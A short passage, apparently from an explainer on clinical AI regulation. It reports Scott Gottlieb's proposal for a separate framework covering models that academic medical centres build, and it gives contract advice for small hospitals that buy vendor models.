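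Some of those hospitals build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. A separate framework could make local retraining easier where the staff and data exist. A small hospital that buys its model would still depend on the vendor's plan. Before signing a contract, it should ask which local changes the plan permits and how many of its patients each test would need.
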